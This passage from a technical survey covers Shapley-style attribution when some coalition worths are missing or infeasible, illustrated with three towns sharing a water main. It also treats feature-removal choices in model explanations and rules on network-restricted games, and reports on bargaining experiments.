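A range doesn't give each player a single payoff, so some rules average over the completions to get one. Bok and Černý do this for games in which only the solo worths and the worth of the grand coalition are known. They assume that the game is 1-convex, which puts two conditions on the amount each player adds to the group of all the others. If everyone outside a coalition received that amount, the rest of v(N) must be at least what the coalition could earn by itself. The amounts for all players must also add up to at least v(N).

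In larger games, this assumption puts no lower limit on some of the missing worths, so the completions have no ordinary average. Bok and Černý average the n extreme completions instead. In each of these, one player brings the whole surplus to any coalition they join, while the others bring only their solo worths. The Shapley value of the average game is

$$v(i)+\frac{1}{n}\Big[v(N)-\sum_{j\in N}v(j)\Big]$$

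Each player gets their solo worth plus an equal share of the surplus. Bok and Černý call this the average value. Two other standard rules, the τ-value and the nucleolus, give the same payoffs. Bok and Černý also prove that the average value is the only efficient rule that treats players with equal solo worths equally and adds each player's solo worth directly to their payoff.

The average value gives each of the three towns 40, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Measuring the two linked pairs then rules out the assumption that the game is 1-convex, whatever the value of x. A adds 90 to the savings of the other two, and C adds 60. Paying them these amounts would take 150, more than the 120 available, and leave B with −30, less than the 0 it saves alone.

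*A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* (Černý, 2025) introduces a more recent rule that can use any measured coalitions. It calls two coalitions indistinguishable if exactly the same known coalitions contain them. The known worths then determine only the sum of their dividends, not the individual dividends. The paper's uniform-dividend value gives indistinguishable coalitions equal dividends and takes the Shapley value of the resulting game.

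In the example, the dividends of {A,C} and {A,B,C} both count towards only one known worth, that of the grand coalition. They add up to 30, so each gets 15. This makes x = 15 and gives A 42.5, B 50 and C 27.5.

Černý proves that this value is the average Shapley value over all positive completions, with each completion equally likely. The theorem requires at least one positive completion, a known worth for the grand coalition, and a family of known coalitions that is closed under intersection. This last condition means that if two coalitions are known, so is the coalition of their common members.

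Other ways of choosing x lead to very different payoffs:

| Choice of v(AC) | x | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,C} has no dividend | 0 | 40 | 55 | 25 |
| Average over positive completions | 15 | 42.5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Average over convex completions | 30 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Average over superadditive completions | 60 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| {A,C} earns as much as the smallest known coalition containing it | 120 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

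The three averages all treat every x in the allowed range as equally likely, but they give B payoffs from 35 to 50 because the classes of games allow different ranges. Using an average is therefore no more neutral than choosing a class. A reader who sees only an average payoff of 50 also can't tell that the true value could be 25, so the range of possible payoffs should be reported alongside it.

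Černý argues that the choice of rule should depend on why a worth is missing. In his example, three players earn 1 each alone, players 1 and 3 earn 3 together, as do players 2 and 3, and all three together earn 7. The worth of players 1 and 2 together is missing. If these two cannot cooperate, it is reasonable to give their coalition no dividend, which rewards player 3 for being able to work with either. If they can cooperate but their joint worth is unknown, the uniform-dividend value sets it to 3, the same as for the other pairs, and each player gets 7/3.

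The uniform-dividend value violates a version of Myerson's fairness condition, which requires that losing the worth of a coalition change its members' payoffs equally. If the towns lost the study of A and B, the value would become 40 for each town, so A would lose 2.5 and B would lose 10. With no dividend for unknown coalitions, A and B would lose 10 each. The violation seems a weak objection when worths are unknown, because A and B could still work together after the study was lost. Equal losses make more sense when the two players lose the ability to cooperate.

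The more practical limitation is that few families of coalitions meet the condition on intersections. Among families that include the empty and grand coalitions, Černý found that about 14% meet it with four players and 0.1% with five. He found none in a random sample of two million families with six players. The rule still gave a single answer for about 72% of the six-player families, but the theorem about averages does not cover cases where the condition fails.

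### Choosing which coalitions to measure

When the players can run a few more studies, they need to know which ones would narrow the ranges most. Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games*, measure the remaining uncertainty by the claims optimistic players could make. The paper assumes that the game is superadditive with non-negative worths, and that the worths of single players and the grand coalition are known.

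The first step is to find limits for each missing worth. A coalition S must earn at least as much as it could by splitting into known coalitions, so its lower limit $\underline v(S)$ is the best total from such a split. For the upper limit, one takes each known coalition T that contains S and subtracts what the rest of T could earn apart:

$$\overline v(S)=\min_{T\in K,\ T\supseteq S}\big[v(T)-\underline v(T\setminus S)\big]$$

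Player i's Shapley value is highest when every coalition with i is at its upper limit and every coalition without i is at its lower limit. These choices always form a superadditive game together, so this highest value is possible. Adding up the highest values of all players and subtracting v(N) gives what Úradník and colleagues call the cumulative utopian gap. It equals

$$\sum_{S}\frac{s!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\big[\overline v(S)-\underline v(S)\big]$$

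The three towns' highest values are 60, 55 and 45, which add up to 160, so the gap is 40. The formula gives the same result, since {A,C} has a weight of 1/3 and a range of 120. If nobody had measured any pair, the gap would be 120, and each pair measured would reduce it by 40.

With more players, the choice of which coalition to measure matters. Úradník and colleagues give the example of a factory owner and three workers. Each worker produces a fixed amount if the owner is present, and nobody produces anything otherwise. Suppose the amount is 12, so the total is 36. Before any measurements, each of the four players could claim 27, and the gap is 72. The table compares a greedy method, which always chooses the next measurement that reduces the gap most, with the best set of four measurements. O is the owner, and 1, 2 and 3 are the workers.

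| Measurement | Greedy choice | Gap | Best set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | {1,2,3} | 45 | {1,2,3} | 45 |
| Second | {O,1,2} | 32 | {O,1,2} | 32 |
| Third | {O,3} | 20 | {O,1,3} | 21 |
| Fourth | {O,1,3} | 14 | {O,2,3} | 12 |

The first measurement is so informative because a coalition's worth is an upper limit on the worth of every smaller coalition inside it. The three workers produce nothing together, so no pair of them can produce anything either. The greedy method does slightly better at the third step and slightly worse at the fourth. With up to four players, it always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction, but the property behind this guarantee can fail with five.

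In practice, whoever plans the measurements doesn't know the game in advance, so Úradník and colleagues assume the planner knows only how likely various games are. They tested methods that fix the list of coalitions to measure beforehand and a reinforcement-learning method that chooses each coalition after seeing the earlier results. The test games had five players and were either factory games with a randomly chosen owner or random convex games.

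All the methods reduced the gap much faster than measuring coalitions at random. In the factory games, the learning method at first did about as well as the fixed lists and later came close to methods that knew the true worths in advance. Greedy lists did about as well as the best lists, though with five players the search for the best lists averaged over only ten sampled games. Of the two, only the greedy method is practical, because finding the best lists of up to twelve measurements took about 60 hours with five players, and Úradník and colleagues estimate that it would take over 100 years with six.

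In the convex games, five measurements removed about 99% of the gap, although 25 coalitions were unknown at the start. The methods tended to choose the five coalitions that lacked just one player. With more players, measuring only the coalitions that lacked one player left an even smaller gap. Leave-one-out uses the same measurements, but it credits each player with the worth lost when that player is absent, whereas here the measurements limit the possible worths of all the other coalitions.

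This result is encouraging for games known to be convex. It is of little use for training data, where suppliers often duplicate each other and a player adds less to a larger coalition. It also does not extend to superadditive games in general. If every merger of separate coalitions produces a strict gain, even one missing worth leaves a positive gap.

### Learning from the coalitions that happen to occur

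Sometimes nobody can choose which coalitions to measure. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, consider how to divide a phone's battery use among its apps. Two apps that need the phone's location can share one GPS reading, so together they use less than the sum of what they use separately. The records show battery use only for the combinations of apps that ran. They model the recorded combinations as independent draws from a probability distribution D over coalitions.

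One approach is to predict the missing worths and then apply an ordinary attribution rule. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) studies when this is possible for several types of game, including those in which a coalition's worth depends on the links among its members. It requires the predictions to be probably approximately correct for new coalitions drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones. Earlier work had found that learning even games in which every worth is 0 or 1 takes, in general, a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players.

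Stability turns out to be easier to learn than the game itself. The core is the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its worth, so that no group would gain by leaving. Balkanski and colleagues find a division that meets this condition for every coalition in the sample, without estimating any other worths. If the sample is large enough, the division $x$ will very probably satisfy

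$$\Pr_{S\sim D}\Big[\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ \ge\ v(S)\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where δ is the share of failures one is willing to accept. They state the result for costs, where the inequality is reversed. It holds for every game with a nonempty core, provided v(N) is known, and the required sample grows only in proportion to the number of players. If the core is empty, a division can still pass the same test, as *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) notes, but it may have to pay out more than v(N).

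The guarantee covers only the kinds of coalition that appear in the records. If A and C never appear as a pair, a division of 10 for A, 100 for B and 10 for C passes every test. A and B get 110 together, as do B and C, which is far more than either pair can save. A and C get only 20 together, so if they could save 90, they would have a strong reason to leave. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee even approximate stability for every coalition from a reasonable number of samples, including when all coalitions are equally likely to appear.

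The Shapley value is harder to recover than a stable division, because many divisions can be stable but the Shapley value requires the right payoff for each player. If costs add up and players appear independently, one can estimate a player's cost by subtracting the average cost of samples without the player from the average cost of samples with the player. More generally, suppose a player's additional cost never rises as the coalition grows, and never falls below a fraction 1 − κ of the player's solo cost. When all coalitions are equally likely to appear, Balkanski and colleagues can estimate the Shapley value to within a factor of √(1 − κ), and they prove that no method can do better in general. For example, the factor is 1/2 if additional costs can fall to a quarter of the solo cost, and there is no guarantee if they can fall to zero.

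Accurately predicting the worths that usually occur is not enough for a fair division, because the Shapley value gives considerable weight to small coalitions, which random samples rarely include. Suppose 20 of 40 apps use a service that costs 1 whenever at least one of them is running. In a random combination of apps, the chance that none of the 20 is running is about one in a million. Nearly every record therefore shows a cost of 1, and predicting 1 for every new combination is almost always correct. The Shapley value assigns 1/20 to each of the 20 apps and nothing to the others, but the records contain almost no information about which apps use the service.

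Balkanski and colleagues respond by changing what they estimate. They restate Shapley's axioms in terms of the distribution D and prove that exactly one rule, the data-dependent Shapley value, satisfies them. Samples can approximate this value to any desired accuracy for any bounded game and any distribution. However, the shares now depend on how often each combination occurs. An app could get different shares on two phones with identical energy costs because their owners run different combinations of apps.

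## Redefining absence so that every coalition can be evaluated

One can also avoid missing worths by replacing each absent player with a substitute, or reference state. For example, a credit model that cannot score an applicant without an income figure can do so once an average income is filled in. Every coalition then has a worth, so the usual axioms apply to all coalitions and again determine the Shapley value.

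The result depends on the substitute. If engineers put an automatic pumping station in place of town B, A and C could share a main. If A and C then saved 90, B would get 25, as in the completed game. If a closed valve took B's place instead, A and C would save nothing, and B would get 55, as under the Myerson value.

Researchers have studied this approach most closely for model features, but a simpler model can also replace an absent agent in a team.

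### Three ways to remove a feature

Let f be the model and x the input whose prediction we want to explain. Write $x_S$ for the values of the features in S, and X for a random case from the data. There are three main ways to define the worth of S:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{N\setminus S}),\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

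A fixed baseline x′ replaces absent features with one set of values, such as zeros. The marginal average, also known as the interventional average, draws the replacements from the data regardless of the features that are present. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that this is the same as averaging the fixed-baseline results over baselines drawn from the data. The conditional expectation uses only cases that match x on the features in S.

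*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the choice matters with a small model that uses only one of two features that are always equal. Suppose a lender gives one point to applicants who own a home and ignores whether they have home insurance. In the data, half of the applicants have both and half have neither. The table explains the score of an applicant who has both.

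| Reference state | v(neither) | v(home) | v(insurance) | v(both) | Home's share | Insurance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline with neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal average | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional expectation | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The fixed baseline compares the applicant with someone who has neither feature, so there is one point to explain. The other two versions compare the applicant with the average, which leaves half a point. Under the conditional expectation, insurance shares the credit because anyone who knows that the applicant is insured can infer that they own a home.

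Choosing the baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, suggest that a rejected loan applicant might want a baseline of the same age, so that the explanation credits only features the applicant can change. But the choice can also change how credit is divided. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets 1/2 if the baseline sets both to 0, but the second gets all the credit if the baseline sets only that feature to 0.

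### Inputs that never occur

Fixed baselines and marginal averages can both require the model to score cases that do not exist. In the lending example, the marginal average needs scores for a homeowner without insurance and for an insured applicant without a home. Let these scores be a and b, and keep the scores of all real applicants the same. The shares are then

$$\phi_{\text{home}}=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{insurance}}=\frac{1+b-a}{4}$$

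The data place no limits on a and b. If a is 0 and b is 1, home ownership gets nothing and insurance gets 1/2. If a is 5 and b is 0, home ownership gets 1.5 and insurance gets −1. The lender would treat every real applicant the same way in both cases.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could use this weakness to hide discrimination. SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley explanations, creates artificial cases by replacing some of a real case's values. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell these artificial cases from real ones. Their classifier then based its decisions on race or gender when a case looked real, and on a harmless feature when it looked artificial.

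They tested the attack on criminal-justice records from Florida, US crime statistics and German credit data. With one harmless feature, it moved race or gender out of first place in 84%, 100% and 85% of explanations respectively. But the disguise changed some real decisions. The disguised classifier agreed with the original on 91% of the Florida records and 80% of the credit cases, but on only 75% of the crime data, where the concealment was complete. A regulator could have noticed the difference only by comparing the two classifiers. Work on defences continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

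An explanation can also go wrong when nobody intends to deceive. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that a model's output on unrealistic inputs is uncontrolled because training never covered them. Frye and colleagues recommend conditional expectations because these stay on the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real cases lie.

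In one experiment, Frye and colleagues used artificial data with 20 features that normally moved together. In the outliers, five features moved the opposite way, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. The marginal average failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. The conditional expectation made far fewer errors. The test favoured it, though, because the researchers knew the data's exact distribution and did not have to estimate it.

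Another experiment used a model trained to predict income from census data and a copy retrained to hide its dependence on sex. The two models made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal average gave sex no credit in the retrained model, while the conditional expectation gave similar explanations for both models.

### Credit for features the model never uses

The conditional expectation has the opposite problem. It can give credit to a feature the model ignores, as it did with the 1/4 for insurance. An applicant who reads that explanation might buy insurance to improve their score, but the score would not change. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional expectation gave credit to the unused features, while the fixed baseline gave them none.

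This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom concerns the worths of coalitions, not the formula inside the model. Adding insurance to the empty coalition raises its worth from 1/2 to 1, so insurance is not a null player. The axioms guarantee a fair division of whatever game the analyst has built, even if that game does not describe the model.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal average on causal grounds. They argue that the model's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the outside world, so we can find an input's effect by setting it by hand and leaving the other inputs as they usually are. If we set the insurance entry to 1, neither the home entry nor the score changes.

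Conditional expectations are also harder to estimate. An applicant's exact income may appear only once in the data, which leaves no other cases to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when every value is unique, whichever feature comes first in an order identifies the case and gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature then gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Smoothing the data avoids this, but the shares then depend on the amount of smoothing. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) add that someone can manipulate conditional values too, by changing a model's behaviour in regions with little data.

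In the lending example, no rule can avoid both objections. For every real applicant, a model that scores only home ownership gives the same score as one that scores only insurance. A rule that uses only real applicants must therefore assign the same shares in both models. A rule that never credits unused features must give insurance nothing in the first model and home ownership nothing in the second. A rule that did both would give nothing to either feature, so the shares could not add up to 1/2.

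Compromise is easier when the features are less tightly linked. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) set features by hand, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but evaluate the model only on the data manifold. They report more accurate explanations than either usual method gives. Someone still has to decide where the manifold ends, and the conflict remains when features are perfectly correlated.

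### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. The marginal average is appropriate for a loan applicant, who wants to know how the lender's model works. The particular model matters less to a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a disease.

They tested the first case by ranking each applicant's features and setting the highest-ranked ones to their average values. Following the marginal ranking reduced predicted default risk much more than following the conditional ranking did. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value equals the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average.

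Chen and colleagues' test of the second case is more informative. They used real gene-expression data to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 than marginal values did when both were used to explain a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Marginal values improved when the model was one that spreads its weight across correlated genes. A better choice of model may therefore provide some of the advantage of conditional values.

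Conditional values can also help identify proxies for a sensitive feature. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality without using body mass index, but conditional values gave it credit because it was correlated with features in the model. An auditor could use this to investigate whether a lender relies indirectly on race, though credit for race alone does not show that the lender does, since a correlated feature can receive credit for other reasons.

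Recent papers disagree about which method is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard and uses pretrained models to estimate them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, use marginal values by default. *InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats the complaint that baselines and marginal averages emphasize a model's algebra too much and the statistics of the data too little.

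*cc-Shapley* (2026) raises a different objection to conditioning. Suppose an illness and an unrelated medicine both raise the same blood reading. Among patients with a high reading, those who take the medicine are less likely to have the illness, because the medicine already explains their reading. Conditioning on the reading therefore gives the medicine credit for predicting an unrelated illness. *cc-Shapley* proposes setting the reading by intervention instead, which requires knowing what causes what.

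The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, gave 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, cases to review with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none. Over 3,735 reviews, no kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy. Conditional explanations raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58%, and explanations using a baseline of average values raised them by 49%. Marginal explanations had no clear effect on confidence. The study suggests that users' confidence is poor evidence for any of these explanations, though it does not show which ones describe the model correctly.

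### Leave-one-out

All three reference states still require a worth for every coalition. Leave-one-out avoids most of this work by crediting each player with what the full group would lose without them:

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The leave-one-out value needs only n + 1 worths, so 20 players require 21 instead of more than a million. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this value conditional importance when the players are features. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on measuring the impact of altruistic projects, calls it counterfactual impact and warns that it can mislead when several people contribute.

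Two simple games show why. In one, either player alone can produce a result worth 1. In the other, the result requires both.

| Game | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Leave-one-out | Total credited | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both essential | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Leave-one-out gives two substitutes no credit because removing either one changes nothing. It gives each of two essential players credit for the whole result because removing either one loses everything. Both errors arise because leave-one-out gives a coalition's full Harsanyi dividend to every member instead of dividing it among them. A dividend shared by two players therefore counts twice, whether it is the +1 of the essential pair or the −1 that cancels the substitutes' individual dividends.

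Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, but not efficiency. Rescaling the credits to add up to v(N) would fix the total for the essential players but not for the substitutes, whose credits are all zero and would stay zero.

Substitutes are common in training data. *Data Shapley* (2019), which applied the Shapley value to data, rejects leave-one-out as inequitable. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a case in which the data fall into groups and any one point from a group is as useful as the whole group. If every group has at least two points, leave-one-out gives every point zero. The Shapley value divides each group's worth equally among its points, so three points in a group worth 0.3 get 0.1 each. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small example dataset in which only one cluster has a single point, and only that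 point has a nonzero leave-one-out value.

These zeros are correct for a buyer who wants to drop only one data point, since dropping any single point with a value of zero loses nothing. But they do not show which points the buyer can drop together. Dropping a whole group because each point in it has a value of zero would lose everything the group contributes.

Leave-one-out can also require the worth of a coalition that cannot form. For the three towns, it gives A 120 − 30 = 90 and C 120 − 60 = 60, which already add up to more than the total. B's credit is 120 − v(AC), but AC cannot form, so the credit depends on what replaces B. It would be 120 if a closed valve replaced B and A and C could save nothing, and 30 if a pumping station replaced B and let them save 90.

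## Whether fairness axioms still single out one rule

If nothing takes B's place when B is absent, {A,C} has no worth, and the main rules for restricted games differ more on B's share than on A's or C's. Each rule is supported by a fairness argument, but they give B anywhere from less than a fifth to more than half of the 120.

| Rule | A | B | C | B first | B second | B last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
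| Connected orders | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Myerson value | 40 | 55 | 25 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Position value | 37.5 | 60 | 22.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average tree solution | 30 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last three columns show why the rules disagree. In this example, every row can be reproduced by averaging what each player adds over arrival orders, if {A,C} is worth 0 and mirror-image orders such as A, B, C and C, B, A are equally likely. B adds nothing when it arrives first, 45 on average when it arrives second and 120 when it arrives last. The rules differ only in how often B arrives in each position.

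The gap between 55 and 22.5 arises entirely because the Myerson value includes the two orders in which B arrives last (A, C, B and C, A, B) and the connected-orders rule leaves them out. The average tree solution puts B last as often as the Myerson value does, but it never puts B first, because B always has another town below it in the tree.

### Shapley's axioms on feasible coalitions

Hellman and Peretz ask what remains of Shapley's theorem if infeasible coalitions have no worth at all. They keep his four axioms but reword the parts that refer to every coalition. Efficiency and additivity stay the same. A null player is now one who never changes the worth of a feasible coalition by joining it, provided the enlarged coalition is also feasible. Symmetry now applies only to relabellings of the players that turn feasible coalitions into feasible coalitions. On the road, the only such relabelling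 swaps A with C. If these two towns exchange roles in the game, they must exchange payoffs, but symmetry doesn't relate B's payoff to A's or C's.

With these changes, there may be no rule that satisfies all four axioms. Hellman and Peretz prove that one exists exactly when a chain of feasible coalitions leads from the empty coalition to the grand coalition, with one player joining or leaving at each step. Given such a chain, crediting the players step by step and then averaging over the permitted relabellings produces a rule that satisfies the axioms.

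If there is no chain, the axioms contradict each other. Suppose every feasible coalition that can be reached from the grand coalition by single steps is worth 1, and the others, including the empty one, are worth 0. No step changes the worth, so every player is null and should get nothing, but efficiency requires the players to share 1. The house sale has no chain, because the owner, the agent and a buyer would all have to arrive at once. The earlier division of its proceeds therefore violates the restated null-player axiom.

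Hellman and Peretz also consider monotonicity, which requires that no player get a negative payoff if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. A rule can satisfy this only if some chain consists entirely of players joining. Such a chain is a feasible order.

### The range the axioms leave for B

The towns do have feasible orders, so the remaining question is how many rules satisfy the axioms. Hellman and Peretz answer it by treating a rule as a flow. The rule assigns a weight to each step in which a player joins a coalition, and a player's payoff is the weighted sum of their marginal contributions. A smaller coalition's worth counts positively toward the payoff of the player who completes it and negatively toward the payoff of the player who joins next. Payoffs must add up to v(N) whatever the smaller coalitions are worth, so the weight flowing into each smaller coalition must equal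 the weight flowing out, and one unit in total flows from the empty coalition to the grand coalition.

On the road, the flow can start with A, B or C. Let b be the weight on starting with B. Symmetry splits the rest equally between A and C, and it also makes the flow from B divide equally towards the other two towns. This leaves b as the only free number:

$$x_A=45+30b,\qquad x_B=45-45b,\qquad x_C=30+15b$$

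Monotonicity requires every weight to be nonnegative, so b lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that B comes first. B can then get anything from 0 to 45, A from 45 to 75, and C from 30 to 45. Without symmetry, B could get as much as 60, if the order always started with A. The average over connected orders has b = 1/2, but the axioms give no reason to prefer that value.

Without monotonicity, the range has no limits. Setting b to −1 gives B 90 and the other two towns 15 each. The same rule would give B −1 in a game where every nonempty coalition is worth 1. Strengthening additivity to linearity doesn't single out a rule either, since Hellman and Peretz prove that the axioms with linearity determine a single rule only if the axioms with additivity already do.

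The Myerson value, the position value and the average tree solution all give B more than 45. They satisfy efficiency, additivity and the restated symmetry axiom, so the disagreement comes from the null-player axiom. Suppose the three towns save 120 together and no smaller coalition saves anything. B could add something only by joining {A,C}, which cannot form, so B is a null player under the restated axiom and must get nothing from any rule that satisfies the axiom. But the Myerson value and the average tree solution give B 40, and the position value gives B 60.

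This consequence is severe because the towns save nothing without B. The original null-player axiom identifies players whose absence would make no difference, but the restated axiom also covers players whose absence would stop everyone else from cooperating.

### Only complete graphs and rings

Like the road, most connected graphs allow more than one rule. Hellman and Peretz prove that the four axioms and monotonicity determine a single rule on only two kinds of connected graph: complete graphs, in which every two players are linked, and cycles, in which the links form one ring.

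The first part of the proof concerns players whose positions are not interchangeable. For example, in a line of three players, no relabelling that preserves the line swaps an end player with the middle one. One rule can therefore use only orders that start at an end, and another only orders that start in the middle. These rules give different payoffs in a game where every nonempty coalition is worth 1, because the first player to arrive gets everything. The same argument covers every tree with at least three players, including stars.

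Some other graphs treat all players alike but still allow several rules. In these graphs, removing a connected coalition can leave two unlinked players. Some feasible orders therefore end with an unlinked pair and others with a linked pair, and a rule can give more weight to either kind of order. This is impossible only in complete graphs and rings, where removing a connected coalition always leaves a connected group.

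On a ring, different probabilities for the arrival orders all lead to the same payoffs. Suppose four towns lie on a ring road, and three neighbouring towns can save 80 together whether or not the fourth takes part. The middle town of the three can arrive after both its neighbours only if the fourth town already connects them by the other route, so it completes the group only when it arrives last of all four. By symmetry, this happens with probability 1/4, so the middle town gets 20 and its two neighbours get 30 each. The Myerson value divides the 80 equally among the three. So even where the restated axioms determine one rule, that rule can differ from the Myerson value.

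In a star, the difference is much larger. Hellman and Peretz consider a five-player majority vote in which the outer players can join together only through the hub. A winning coalition needs three members, but the hub always arrives first or second, so it never casts the deciding vote. Every rule that satisfies their axioms gives the hub 0 and each outer player 1/4. The Myerson value gives the hub 3/5 and each outer player 1/10, because it also counts orders in which the hub arrives third or later.

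Hellman and Peretz acknowledge that this may seem surprising, since one would expect a hub to have a lot of power when everyone needs it. They explain that the ordinary Shapley value can be measured either by what players add when they join or by what the others lose when they leave. These measures are no longer equivalent when some coalitions are infeasible, because a player can leave only if the remaining players are still connected. The hub can join early, when it adds little, but cannot leave later, when the others would lose the most.

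### Contribution or lucky position

Unlike Myerson's fairness condition, Hellman and Peretz's axioms never compare one network with another, so they place no condition on what B should gain from connecting to C.

This matters if B can refuse the connection. When A–B is the only link, the two towns save 60, and each gets 30 under both the Myerson value and the average over connected orders. Adding a link between B and C doubles the total saving to 120. The average over connected orders then gives A 60 and C 37.5, but B's payoff falls to 22.5, even though the larger saving depends on B. Under the Myerson value, B and C would each gain 25 from the same link.

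The best argument for treating connection as a contribution is still that A and C save nothing without B, whether or not they count as a coalition. If B provides access or keeps a pipe open, the group could lose that service if it doesn't pay for it.

The opposing argument is that B did not choose to lie between A and C, and that its payment can change even when its own actions do not. The direct road between A and C, for example, cut B's Myerson value from 55 to 25, so part of the 55 came from the lack of another route. A group that wants to reward effort or investment has little reason to pay B for that.

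But this argument does not support averaging over connected orders, because that rule penalises the middle town for its position when all three towns are essential. In that case, the Myerson value gives each town 40, whichever one is in the middle. Someone who objects to rewarding luck should prefer this equal division, or try to find out what A and C could do if they had a road. To defend the connected-orders rule, one would have to argue instead that only changes that could actually occur should earn credit.

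The Myerson value is also open to a reasonable objection when worths are not superadditive. Suppose A and C, who are connected only through B, could each earn 12 by serving the same customer, while B earns nothing alone. Every connected coalition containing A or C then earns exactly 12. The Myerson value adds the separate worths of A and C when B is absent, which gives 24 even though there is only one customer to serve. Because adding B lowers this total to 12, the Myerson value charges B 4 and gives A and C 8 each. B never lowers the worth of a feasible coalition, so a monotone rule that uses only feasible worths would not charge B anything.

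Hellman and Peretz warn against representing an impossible coalition as one with a very large loss. If analysts assigned {A,C} a loss of 3,000, the Shapley value would give B 1,055 and charge A 460 and C 475. A larger penalty would make these payments more extreme, even though the coalition was already impossible. The Myerson value avoids this because it uses what the two towns would earn separately instead of a penalty.

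### What people do in bargaining experiments

Experiments can show whether people in the middle of a network usually obtain the payoffs a rule predicts, though they cannot show which division is fair. There is little direct evidence on the Myerson value. In *Fair ultimatum*, Navarro and Veszteg tested a bargaining procedure that in theory leads to the Myerson value. The procedure ends with an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Their subjects also played an ordinary ultimatum game, because a refusal in the network game might reflect a dislike of low offers more than any view about links.

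More detailed numbers come from an experiment that used no network but had the same worths as a restricted game on a star. In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) divided 250 male students into groups of three to seven, with ten groups of each size. One player owned a right shoe and each of the others owned a left shoe. A coalition with a pair could sell it for 100 points, and single shoes were worthless. Each group bargained over at least ten sales without knowing when the experiment would end. Players in half the groups could send each other written messages, while those in the rest could exchange only offers.

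Suppose the right-shoe owner is the hub of a star, and any two players could earn 100 if they could deal with each other. In the restricted game, a coalition earns 100 only if it contains the hub and at least one other player. With n players, the Myerson value gives the hub 100 − 100/n, which is also the right-shoe owner's Shapley value in the shoe game.

| Group size | Without messages | With messages | Average | Myerson value |
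|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 87.1 | 85.7 |

The averages are within five points of the Myerson value at every group size. On the same star, the position value and the average over connected orders would both give the hub 50 at any group size, while the average tree solution would give it all 100. The observed averages suggest that being indispensable is worth much more than half the total, and that its worth rises with the number of potential partners.

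The close match depends on averaging the two kinds of group. With seven players, the right-shoe owner got nearly 10 points more than the Myerson value without messages and about 7 less with them. Messages allowed the left-shoe owners to agree on demands. In groups of five and seven, more messages coordinating demands were associated with lower payoffs for the right-shoe owner. If the outer players in a real star cannot talk to each other, the groups without messages are the better comparison. In those groups, the right-shoe owners' average payoff rose with experience, from 70.6 points in the first round to 86.8 in the tenth. In the groups with messages, the average also began at 70.6 but showed no significant trend.

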